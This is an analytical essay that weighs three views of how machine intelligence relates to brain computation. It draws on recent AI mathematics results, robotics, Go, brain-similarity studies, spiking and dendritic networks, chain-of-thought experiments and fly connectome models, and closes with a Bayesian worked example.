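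On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed one that does not, as the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* explained that week.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. One might suspect that machines mainly search for counterexamples, which takes patience more than insight. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results that people had found over the past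 decade.

### Software, forecasting and judgement

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models complete 27-hour software tasks half the time and usually match or beat the skilled people who have tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

AI models do worse when nobody can check the answer quickly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People were also better than the models at grading philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning needs a fast and reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, and it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing.

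OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) fits this explanation. It estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. METR's figure for about the same success rate is much longer, at 27 hours, probably because real research tasks depend more on context and have less definite goals. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing code to run finished models.

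Forecasting takes judgement, because a forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence about politics, business and science, and no rule gives the answer. In September 2026 AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines, according to AFP. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. About a year earlier they had led by 20 points. Forecasting also provides plenty of feedback, because developers can measure and improve a program on thousands of past questions with known outcomes. This suggests that models are weak where feedback is scarce, rather than at judgement in general.

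### Robots

Moravec expected robots to master simple chores first and abstract reasoning last, about thirty years later. Machines have done it in the opposite order. He also expected reasoning programs to descend from the theorem provers of the 1990s, and he was partly right. A neural network and a mathematician found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer checked it in Lean, a language descended from those provers.

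Robots for simple chores are behind the schedule Moravec forecast. In 1999 he expected them by 2010, with 5,000 MIPS. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) changed this to 2020 and 10,000 MIPS. His forecast had slipped ten years in four, although by his own account computing power was still growing fast. In the same article he also estimated the date by treating the time evolution took as a guide to the difficulty of the engineering. Nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains like a guppy's about 200 million years later. Robots had made the same progress in about 20 years, so the remaining 350 million years of evolution should take them about 35, or until 2038. This method also puts abstract reasoning at the end, because it evolved last.

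Robots with narrower jobs have done well. In 1999 Moravec counted about 10,000 commercial mobile robots worldwide, and by mid-2025 Amazon alone had a million in its warehouses. Waymo's cars carry passengers through city traffic without a driver. Teaching robots to walk has also become much easier. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once on a single graphics chip. The copies learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in twenty, and the learned controller then worked on the real robot.

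Manual work is harder for machines. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested programs on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning program, by Ilia Larchenko and colleagues, scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have employees steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Robotics is advancing quickly, so results from 2025 may understate what robots could do by the end of 2026.

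A lack of computing power does not seem to explain why robots still cannot match animals. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers. By Moravec's figures, that is ten times the power of a human brain and 10,000 times that of a mouse brain. No robot can yet live as a mouse does, climbing, digging, catching insects and turning seeds over in its paws. Moravec said that it would count against his argument if robots with enough computing power still lacked animal skills.

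However, the networks that control robots are small. π0, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence described in 2024, has 3.3 billion parameters, while a mouse has a few hundred billion synapses (about 70 million neurons with several thousand synapses each). One obstacle to larger networks is the speed of memory. Jetson Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, so if a robot has to choose its next movement ten times a second and reads every weight each time, the weights can take up at most 27 gigabytes. That would still allow a network several times larger than π0. A robot can also use a bigger model in a data centre, but then it has to wait for each reply.

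A shortage of data is probably more important. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot experience, roughly as long as a two-year-old child has been awake. Language models could learn from trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody had recorded the forces and finger positions involved in washing dishes. Simulation filled this gap for walking because a stiff leg on solid ground is fairly easy to simulate, but cloth, liquids and slippery plates are much harder.

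Moravec thought in 1999 that arms good enough for manual work already existed and that only the artificial brain was missing. Remote control gives some idea of how much a robot's body matters, because a human brain does the thinking. When a person steers NEO, the robot can do many chores that its own program cannot, but it does them slowly. In a 2025 test by the *Wall Street Journal*, a person steering it took minutes to load a few dishes into a dishwasher. Part of the trouble is that many robot hands have no touch sensors, while the skin on the gripping side of a human hand has about 17,000, as Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated in 1979. Bodies cannot be the whole problem, because programs also fail at household tasks in simulation, where nothing breaks or wears out.

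Robots also have to be very reliable. Moravec found that customers rejected a robot unless it worked for six months without a serious problem. At 20 chores a day, six months is about 3,600 chores, so a household robot could fail at no more than about one in 3,600. METR usually quotes the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, though its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives figures for 80 percent. A programmer can accept such rates because a failed attempt at a program does little harm and the computer can try again, which a robot can't do once it has dropped a glass.

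Better methods are helping here without more powerful hardware. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that it had let robots practise tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, and trained the network on its own successes and failures. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. If such progress continues, robots lack experience rather than some ability that only brains can have. If robots still cannot clear a table after another ten or twenty years of such training, Moravec's assumption will be in doubt.

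### A forecast from the trend in Go

Computer Go shows how a trend can mislead in the other direction. Sutton's slides from the mid-2010s include a graph of the best Go programs since 1996. Progress was slow until about 2005, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo search, in which a program judges a position by playing many partly random games from it and counting the wins. The programs then improved steadily from mediocre to strong amateur level. Extending the line implied that a computer would become world champion in 2025.

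In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. The forecast was wrong by eight or nine years.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), by David Silver and colleagues, explains how AlphaGo worked. The program still used Monte Carlo search, but neural networks guided it. One network, trained on 30 million positions from games between strong players, selected moves worth considering. It could predict the players' next move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program. Another network estimated who was likely to win from a given position, so the search did not have to rely only on playing games to the end.

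The paper's ratings also show that AlphaGo gained more from its networks than from extra hardware during play. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven, the best earlier commercial program was rated 1,929. AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on one machine with eight graphics chips, and spreading it over many machines with 176 graphics chips in total added only another 250 points. Training the networks took about four weeks on 50 graphics chips, far more than the hobbyists and small university groups behind most earlier programs could afford.

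The trend broke because it described one method used by people with small budgets, and the method and the budgets changed at once. The new method was deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, which was already publicly known when DeepMind applied it to Go. Sutton noted on another slide that it had overtaken older methods in speech and vision within two or three years.

Forecasters made a similar mistake about the Riemann hypothesis. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s. A week before Alpöge's announcement, they still expected one in 2035, according to thezvi. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

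Some trends have held, including growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best model would complete half of software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress looked faster. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though the comparison is loose because METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

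Moravec's forecast was too optimistic about robots. Computing power grew about as much as the forecast required, but problems with data and touch, which his graph did not include, held robots back.

### What kind of machine succeeded

The machines behind these results are neural networks on parallel chips, with far fewer parameters than a person has synapses.

| Network | Parameters | Human synapses for each parameter |
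|---|---|---|
| π0 (robot control, 2024) | 3.3 billion | 30,000 to 300,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 570 to 5,700 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 185 to 1,850 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 36 to 360 |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their newest models, which may be larger than Kimi K3, but one can still estimate how much computation a mathematical discovery took. Leech and colleagues guess that OpenAI's model produced between 1 million and 20 million tokens for each of its results. If the model was the size of Kimi K3 and used every parameter for every token, 20 million tokens would take about 10^20 operations. A brain does that many in about 310 hours, or eight working weeks, on Moravec's estimate, and in 31 hours on Carlsmith's. Most of the model's attempts failed, and if each failure took as much computation as a success, the total for each result rises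 to between 8 and 84 weeks of a brain's work. Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades.

This is good evidence for one part of the power-matching view, that a machine with about the brain's computing power, or less, can do some of the hardest intellectual work without copying the brain's structure. It is also some evidence against McCarthy's belief that computing power was never the obstacle, because these abilities appeared only once computers were millions of times faster than the 1-MIPS machines of the 1970s. But the other part of the view, that enough power brings the full range of abilities, has not held so far. Robots still lack the skills despite having enough computing power, and training the successful systems took vastly more computation than running them.

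The long chains of steps are the best support for the different-hardware view. A person speaking at an ordinary pace would need about ten months of full-time work to say 20 million tokens, or about 15 million words, aloud. The model needed about three hours of computing, though some of those words probably belonged to separate attempts that ran side by side. Exact tools were just as important. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a Lean library of 17 million lines. A person who checked one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days and would make mistakes. Computers checked it in hours, and the organizations that maintain Lean and its main library declared the proof correct the day after its release.

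Training on a broad range of literature also helped. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls the common saying that each mathematician has only a few tricks. One of his own, which replaces a smooth geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. A model trained on most of the published literature can try thousands of people's tricks. This advantage comes more from copying and large-scale training than from exact memory, since networks often reproduce their training material inaccurately.

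Other parts of the different-hardware view have proved less accurate. Most of its early supporters expected intelligence to come from programs that people understood rather than from large neural networks. People added the exact tools later, to catch the networks' mistakes.

The same results count most strongly against the complexity-matching view. Claude has produced original mathematics without dendrites, spikes or anything that corresponds to an NMDA receptor, so such work does not require them. A defender of the view can still point to what machines do badly, such as handling objects, choosing research directions and learning on the job, but would have to show that each weakness comes from a missing detail of the brain. For dexterity, the closest candidate for what is missing is the skin of the hand, which is not part of the brain.

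## Tests that would separate the views

If an AI system became as good as people at some hard job, that would not settle the dispute, because supporters of each view could explain it afterwards. A supporter of the power-matching view could point out that chips had already passed the brain's computing power. A supporter of the different-hardware view could credit long chains of steps and exact tools. A supporter of the complexity-matching view could answer that neural networks began as a rough copy of the brain, and that this one learned its job from what people had written.

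Commentators draw opposite lessons from the same AI successes. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* presents recent AI as a departure from neuroscience and describes transformers, the networks behind most language models, as strikingly unlike brains. Hurt's *AI and the Human Brain* quotes the reply that it is "no accident" that the most biologically inspired models perform best. Two neuroscientists also differ in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Srikanth Ramaswamy expects added biological detail to help machines reason, while Thomas Naselaris thinks AI researchers are finding new routes to intelligence. Failures are just as easy to explain away, because Moravec set no deadline for his test.

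A test is useful only if the views lead to different predictions before the result is known. The table lists four such tests and the result expected under each view.

| Test | Power-matching view | Complexity-matching view | Different-hardware view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: compare AI systems with brains as the systems improve | no firm prediction | likeness keeps rising with ability | likeness levels off or falls |
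| Added detail: give networks dendrites or spikes at equal computation | little gain | clear gain, especially where machines are weak | little gain, or a loss |
| Removal: forbid long chains of steps or exact memory at equal computation | little loss | no firm prediction | large loss |
| Copying: simulate a mapped nervous system with very simple neurons | behaviour roughly right | behaviour wrong until the model includes the cells' details | no firm prediction |

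### Do better systems become more like brains?

Researchers compare a network with a brain by showing both the same pictures or text. They fit a formula that predicts the brain's responses from the activity of the network's units, then test it on pictures or sentences they didn't use for fitting. They usually adjust the score for how well the predictions match to allow for noise in the recordings, so that 1 is the best possible match.

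In vision, more able networks matched the brain more closely for some years, but then the match stopped improving. Ability is usually measured with ImageNet, a test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps to recognize objects. The networks that did best on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) put the turning point at about 70 percent accuracy, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. A 2023 network that outperformed people at labelling photographs predicted the responses no better than a small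 network from 2019.

These networks came from many laboratories and differed in many ways. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. The match to neurons did not decline, but it levelled off at about 0.48. The match to behaviour, which measures whether a network confuses the same objects as a primate does, kept rising. By their formula, it would eventually approach a perfect match, but each halving of the remaining mismatch would take about 100,000 times as much training computation.

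So networks can come to make the same mistakes as primates while their internal activity stays quite different. This counts somewhat against the complexity-matching view, at least for recognizing objects. But the mismatch may come from what the networks learn from rather than how they are built. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained some networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people find informative. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any others, with no change to their basic design.

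The evidence on language is more mixed. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for the complexity-matching view. It compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs, using written captions in place of the photographs for the language models. Models that performed better matched the brain more closely, with a correlation between performance and brain match of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. During training, the match improved before performance did.

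However, Shen's group used a measure called centered kernel alignment. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found this measure unreliable for language because it gave a model about the same score for random strings of tokens as for the sentences people had read. Using a different measure, they followed eight models of increasing size through training on 300 billion tokens. The match to the brain's language areas leveled off after about 8 billion tokens, while the models kept improving at reasoning and knowledge of the world. Untrained models scored about half as high as the trained ones.

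This does not show that the models reason differently from people. The study looked only at the brain's language areas, and human reasoning probably happens mostly elsewhere, since patients with damage to those areas often lose their speech but can still do mathematics. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing reasoning, using existing brain scans of 32 people working out the rules of unfamiliar video games. Language models trained to reason predicted the players' brain activity about ten times better than programs that had learned each game from scratch. But the match came from how the models represented the state of the game, not from their planning.

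Two other comparisons with the brain gave opposite results for larger language models. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used existing brain recordings of three people listening to ten hours of audiobooks. A model's early layers best matched the brain's early response to a word, and its deep layers best matched the later response. In a family of eight models, the correlation between layer order and response timing rose from 0.44 in the smallest to 0.96 in the largest, with the gains levelling off at larger sizes. Lin and Schuler (2026), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used only each model's estimate of how predictable every word was. In three families with 17 models between them, estimates from the larger models fitted brain scans worse. Larger models have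 memorised so much text that they predict rare names and phrases better than people do.

All these studies observe models as they are, but Merlin and Toneva (2026) changed them in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They trained three small language models to keep predicting words while losing the information that a formula could use to predict brain scans of people reading stories. Control models went through the same training with the scans in the wrong order. On more than 200 datasets that test grammar, meaning and reasoning, the less brain-like models generally did worse than the controls, although the effect was weak for one of the three. Models trained to become more brain-like did better.

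This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it has a serious confound. Brain activity during reading depends on what the words mean and how the sentence is structured. Removing whatever predicts that activity therefore removes information about meaning and grammar, which any reader needs regardless of what it is made of. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) argues more generally that good predictions of brain activity do not establish a shared mechanism.

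Sometimes the shared information is trivial. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found that simple features, such as a sentence's length, its position in the passage and the meanings of single words, could explain most of the match in one widely used dataset. Larger models also give the formula more numbers as input. According to a study described in the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), their advantage shrinks or even reverses after a correction for this.

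### Do dendrites, spikes or brain-like chips help?

Dendrites can help small networks. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) gave artificial units branches that each receive only part of an image. These networks beat standard ones on several image-recognition tasks with far fewer parameters. Machines are weak at learning many tasks without letting one interfere with another, but *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) reports that a network with dendrites did this far better than a plain network with 500,000 more parameters.

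That second result fits the complexity-matching view well, because the plain network's extra size did not make up for the missing dendrites. But the dendrites helped by letting a signal about the current task control which units took part. Engineers can get a similar effect without dendrites, for example with the mixtures of experts used in many large language models.

The gains may also disappear in larger networks. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, compared neurons with dendrites to neurons without them, keeping the number of connections the same. Dendrites improved image recognition in small groups of neurons, but little of the benefit remained with 64 neurons. More levels of branching helped on noisy images but not on clean ones, and only when the branches combined their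 signals roughly as a living membrane does. Dendrites may therefore matter more for coping with unreliable signals than for raw ability, and a chip's signals are very reliable.

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) compared spiking language models, whose units either fire or stay silent, with otherwise similar models whose units output ordinary numbers. They trained both kinds with the same amount of computation, at four different budgets, and found the best model size for each kind at each budget. At the smallest budget, 3 × 10^17 operations, the spiking model gave the correct next token a probability about 29 percent lower on average than the ordinary model did. At the largest, 10^19 operations, the probability was about 20 percent lower.

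| Training operations | Error of ordinary model (nats) | Error of spiking model (nats) | Cost of spiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.338 |
| 10^18 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.266 |
| 10^19 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.225 |

A nat is a unit of surprise, so a lower figure means better predictions. By interpolation, the ordinary model needed only about a quarter of the largest amount of computation tested to predict as well as the spiking model did with all of it. The gap between the models shrinks by about 0.075 nats with each tenfold increase in computation. If that trend continued, the spiking model would catch up with the ordinary one at around 10^22 operations, though it would not yet be better. That is still far below the largest training runs, but nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far.

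*Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) separates the effects of dendrites and spikes. A network with dendrite-like compartments learned from examples in its input, and its predictions explained 83 percent of the variation in the answers. Adding spikes lowered that figure by three percentage points.

Biologists have good explanations for why brains have these features anyway. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* presents dendrites as a way to reduce wiring. Wiring takes up space in a skull, but a network that runs on an ordinary chip has no physical wiring of its own. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) argues that a brain needs dendritic compartments to learn powerfully when each synapse can use only nearby signals. A training program can send error signals to every parameter in the network, so it has no such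 restriction.

Brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips compute only when a spike or some other change arrives. So far they mainly save energy. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip. In preliminary tests it produced text up to three times as fast as a standard model on a small graphics chip, and used half the energy. But the researchers changed the model as well as the chip, so part of the gain may come from the model. Patel and Singh cite a fully spiking language model, with at most 216 million parameters, that used about a fifth of the energy of an ordinary one. The language model Kimi K3 has about 13,000 times as many parameters. Intel's biggest announced neuromorphic computer, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128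 billion synapses, at most about a thousandth as many synapses as the brain.

The main confound in all these comparisons is effort. Thousands of engineers have spent more than a decade improving plain networks and the chips that run them, while few people work on spikes or dendrites, so comparisons at equal computation still favor plain networks. The experiments also use only images and short texts. A convincing positive result would be a network with dendrites that beats the best plain network at household chores, with the same amount of computation and at a realistic size.

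### What does a model lose without long chains or exact memory?

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in sequence to produce one token. For a longer chain of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The most direct test of the different-hardware view is to prevent the model from doing this while still letting it perform the same number of operations.

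In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave PaLM a set of school arithmetic problems. It solved about 18 percent when it had to answer immediately and 57 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. Writing also gives a model more computation, so to test whether that explained the gain, they had models write a row of dots instead. The dots added computation but carried no intermediate results, and accuracy was no better than with an immediate answer. A year later Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried rows of dots as long as the reasoning they replaced and got the same result. In these experiments, extra computation helped only when the models used it to write out intermediate results.

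Those models had never learned to use dots. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small networks to use them on a puzzle that a machine can split into many independent parts. The networks solved it almost perfectly with the dots but often failed without them. Newer models benefit somewhat even without such training. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported in December 2025 that filler text raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on a set of mathematics problems from about 45 to 51 percent when it had to answer without reasoning. Answering this way, the model could solve half of the problems that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes.

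Another way to hold total computation steady is to replace one long chain with many short ones. OpenAI's 2024 results on a math competition for American high-school students approximate this test. GPT-4o, which wrote short solutions, got 9 percent of the problems right. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score only to 13 percent. The company's o1 model, trained to reason at length, scored 74 percent with a single attempt. Sixty-four short solutions add up to tens of thousands of tokens, probably at least as many as one of o1's long ones, so a lack of total computation cannot explain the gap. But part of the gap must come from o1's extra training, since o1 had learned to check its work and start again.

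At small budgets the result can go the other way. In 2025, Wenjie Ma and colleagues at Berkeley made a reasoning model skip its long deliberation and write a solution directly. With about 700 tokens per problem, it solved 51 percent of one mathematics competition's problems, compared with 29 percent when it deliberated first. A long chain of reasoning doesn't help if the budget runs out before it finishes. Several short attempts in parallel can then work better, as one would expect from the power-matching view.

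There is good evidence that long chains of steps help machines solve hard problems, as the different-hardware view holds. But people also do much better on a hard problem with an hour and a notepad than when they must answer instantly. The experiments therefore show only that thinking takes many steps, which nobody disputes. The different-hardware view depends on the stronger claim that machines benefit from chains longer than a person could manage.

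Researchers could test that claim by limiting the model's chain of reasoning to human length. At the pace of ordinary speech, a person can think through about 72,000 words in an eight-hour day. Two copies of a model could be given the same amount of computing for a task that takes a skilled person a day. One would be limited to 72,000 words in sequence and would use the rest of its computing on parallel attempts. The other could use all of its computing on a single chain. If both did equally well, the speed of electronic hardware would make machines faster without making them more capable.

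Removing exact tools also causes large losses in accuracy. In 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues gave a language model arithmetic word problems, then replaced the numbers with much larger ones. When the model did the arithmetic in its own text, its accuracy fell from about 66 to 23 percent. When it wrote a short program and a computer ran it, accuracy fell only from 72 to 61 percent. Running the program added almost no computation. Neural networks share the brain's unreliability at arithmetic, and the same kind of tool makes up for it in both.

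The evidence for external memory is thinner. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its model did 39 percent better on a set of search tasks when it could keep notes in files and old search results were cleared from its working record. Clearing the old results without any notes gave a gain of 29 percent, so forgetting helped more than exact storage did in that test. The tasks were also quite short, and notes should matter most in projects that last for weeks.

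### Does a copy of a nervous system behave like the original?

In October 2024 a consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier version of the map into a working model. Each model neuron adds incoming spikes to a total that slowly decays, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The neurons have no dendrites, and they all have the same settings. The map supplies only the number of synapses between each pair of neurons and whether they excite or inhibit.

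When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis to feed. About 90% of the predictions they could check matched experiments on living flies. The model runs on a laptop. These results are the best evidence yet that a model built from a wiring diagram and crude neurons can reproduce some behaviour, and they count against the strictest form of the complexity-matching view.

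Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring map of the fly's visual system. The map did not include the strength of each synapse or the speed of each neuron, so they trained those values until the network could detect motion. The trained network matched the findings of 26 earlier studies of real neurons, although it had not been trained on recordings of them. The wiring and the task together evidently determine much of what the cells do.

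In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model like Shiu's to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model influenced what the body did next, but separate control programs moved the legs. Much of the lifelike appearance therefore came from the body's software, the main confound in such work. Fitting unknown values by training raises a similar problem, because a flexible enough network might learn the behaviour with almost any wiring. Researchers can control for this by reconnecting the neurons at random, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

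The behaviours modelled so far are mostly reflexes and simple routines. Shiu's model does not simulate learning, hunger or changes in mood, since it leaves out the chemicals that carry such states through a real brain. Supporters of the complexity-matching view would expect the simple model to fail at behaviours that depend on them. A good test would be to train a living fly to avoid a smell, then see which details must be added to the model before it learns to do the same at the same rate.

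Models of the fly have worked better than models of the worm *C. elegans*, even though the worm has less than a four-hundredth as many neurons. One reason may be that most of the worm's neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so a simple firing rule suits them badly. In 2024 a Beijing team published a more detailed worm model with 136 neurons, each divided into many sections. The model worm wriggled towards food in a simulated liquid, but only after the team had adjusted its connections by training. How much detail a copy needs may thus depend on whether the animal's neurons work in a way that a simple rule can capture.

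Whole brain emulation of a mammal is still far off. In 2025 a group of American laboratories published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain about 600,000 times as many. Computing power is no longer the obstacle at the level of simple spiking neurons, since 250 Rubin chips can perform Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 operations per second. Scanning and tracing the tissue, and measuring what each kind of synapse does, will take much longer.

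### What machines inherit from human writing

Nearly all the most capable systems learned from text that people wrote, which affects every comparison between machines and brains. Any resemblance between a language model and a brain may come from that text. Likewise, a model that reasons well without dendrites may be using methods that people, whose brains have dendrites, had already worked out and written down.

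A rough calculation shows how much computation human brains did to write a language model's training text. Llama 3's training text came to about 11 trillion words, which take about 3 × 10^13 seconds to write at 20 words a minute. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the writers' brains did about 3 × 10^28 operations in that time, several hundred times as many as it took to train the largest Llama 3 model. Much of the text is careless or copied, so the useful part is smaller, but the estimate also leaves out the years the writers spent learning what they wrote about. Forecasters leave out this human contribution when they compare a model's training computation with a brain's lifetime computation.

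The similarity results suggest that what language models inherit from human text affects how closely they match the brain. The game-playing programs that Botos and colleagues trained from scratch needed orders of magnitude more experience than people did, and matched the players' brains much less closely than language models did. But these programs were also much smaller than the language models and had a different design, so the lack of human text is only one possible reason for the weaker match. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) also links how well a model matches the brain across languages to its training data rather than to the type of language.

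The new mathematical proofs do not remove the confound, because Claude used concepts and techniques that mathematicians had developed over centuries. It could not have copied proofs that nobody had written, but it might never have been able to begin without that earlier work.

A few narrow systems have learned without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same for chess and the Japanese game shogi. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network had developed many concepts that chess players use, such as king safety. A system can therefore come to resemble human thinking in some ways because it works on the same problem. Lisa Schut and colleagues later found ideas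 in the network that were new to grandmasters, who learned to use some of them.

Board games are a very favourable case because the rules are short and exact, a program can play millions of games a day, and every game ends with a clear result. People also chose the game and supplied the rules and the method of search. Nothing comparable exists for law, biology or running a company.

A much better test would be to raise artificial agents in a rich simulated world, with no human text, pictures or demonstrations, and see whether they invent language, tools and mathematics. The possible outcomes would separate the views fairly well:

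- If plain networks succeeded with about as much computation as a brain uses in a lifetime, that would strongly support the power-matching view.
- If plain networks failed even with vastly more computation, but networks with dendrites or other brain-like details succeeded, the complexity-matching view would be right about something important.
- If the agents succeeded only when they could run very long chains and copy exact memories to each other, that would favour the different-hardware view.
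- If plain networks succeeded only with computation closer to Cotra's evolution anchor, evolution's work on the brain would turn out to have been worth an enormous amount of computing, and current AI would owe much of its low cost to human writing.

Such an experiment may be too expensive to run in full. In a cheaper version, researchers would train several models of the same size, removing more of one subject, such as probability theory, from each successive model's training text. They would then measure how much extra computation each model needed to work out the missing material.

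### A worked example in odds

We can combine results with Bayes' rule. After each result, the new odds of the first view against the second are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the result if the first view is true and divided by its probability if the second is true.

Two results can be used to compare the different-hardware and complexity-matching views, starting from even odds and using illustrative probabilities. The first is that dots in place of written reasoning brought no gain. If this result had a probability of 0.8 on the different-hardware view and 0.4 on the complexity-matching view, it would double the odds in favour of different hardware. The second is Merlin and Toneva's finding that less brain-like models do worse at language. If this had a probability of 0.3 on the different-hardware view and 0.6 on the complexity-matching view, it would halve those odds. Together,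 the two results would leave the odds even.

Confounds could raise two of these probabilities. People need chains of steps too, so a supporter of the complexity-matching view might have expected the result with the dots almost as confidently, at 0.7 instead of 0.4. If removing brain-like information also removes meaning and grammar, a supporter of the different-hardware view should have given Merlin and Toneva's result a probability of perhaps 0.5 instead of 0.3.

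| How one reads the results | Factor from the dots | Factor from the brain scans | Probability of the different-hardware view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at face value | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 | 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 | 50% |
| Allowing for the confound in the brain scans only | 2 | 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 | 63% |
| Allowing for the confound in the dots only | 0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 1.14 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Allowing for both | 1.14 | 0.83 | 49% |

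Two people who accept the same experiments can end up on opposite sides, at 63 and 36 percent, because they allow for different confounds. Someone who allows for both confounds finishes almost exactly at the starting point. The calculation also treats the two results as independent and assumes that one of the two views is right. The truth could be a mixture, with long chains mattering for mathematics and some detail of the brain mattering for dexterity.

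A result that is ten times as probable on one view as on the other would be much harder to dismiss. If someone raised agents without human data, and the outcome had a probability of 0.5 on one view and 0.05 on the other, even odds would become ten to one in favor of the first view. If a critic then persuaded everyone to double the smaller probability, the odds would still be five to one.
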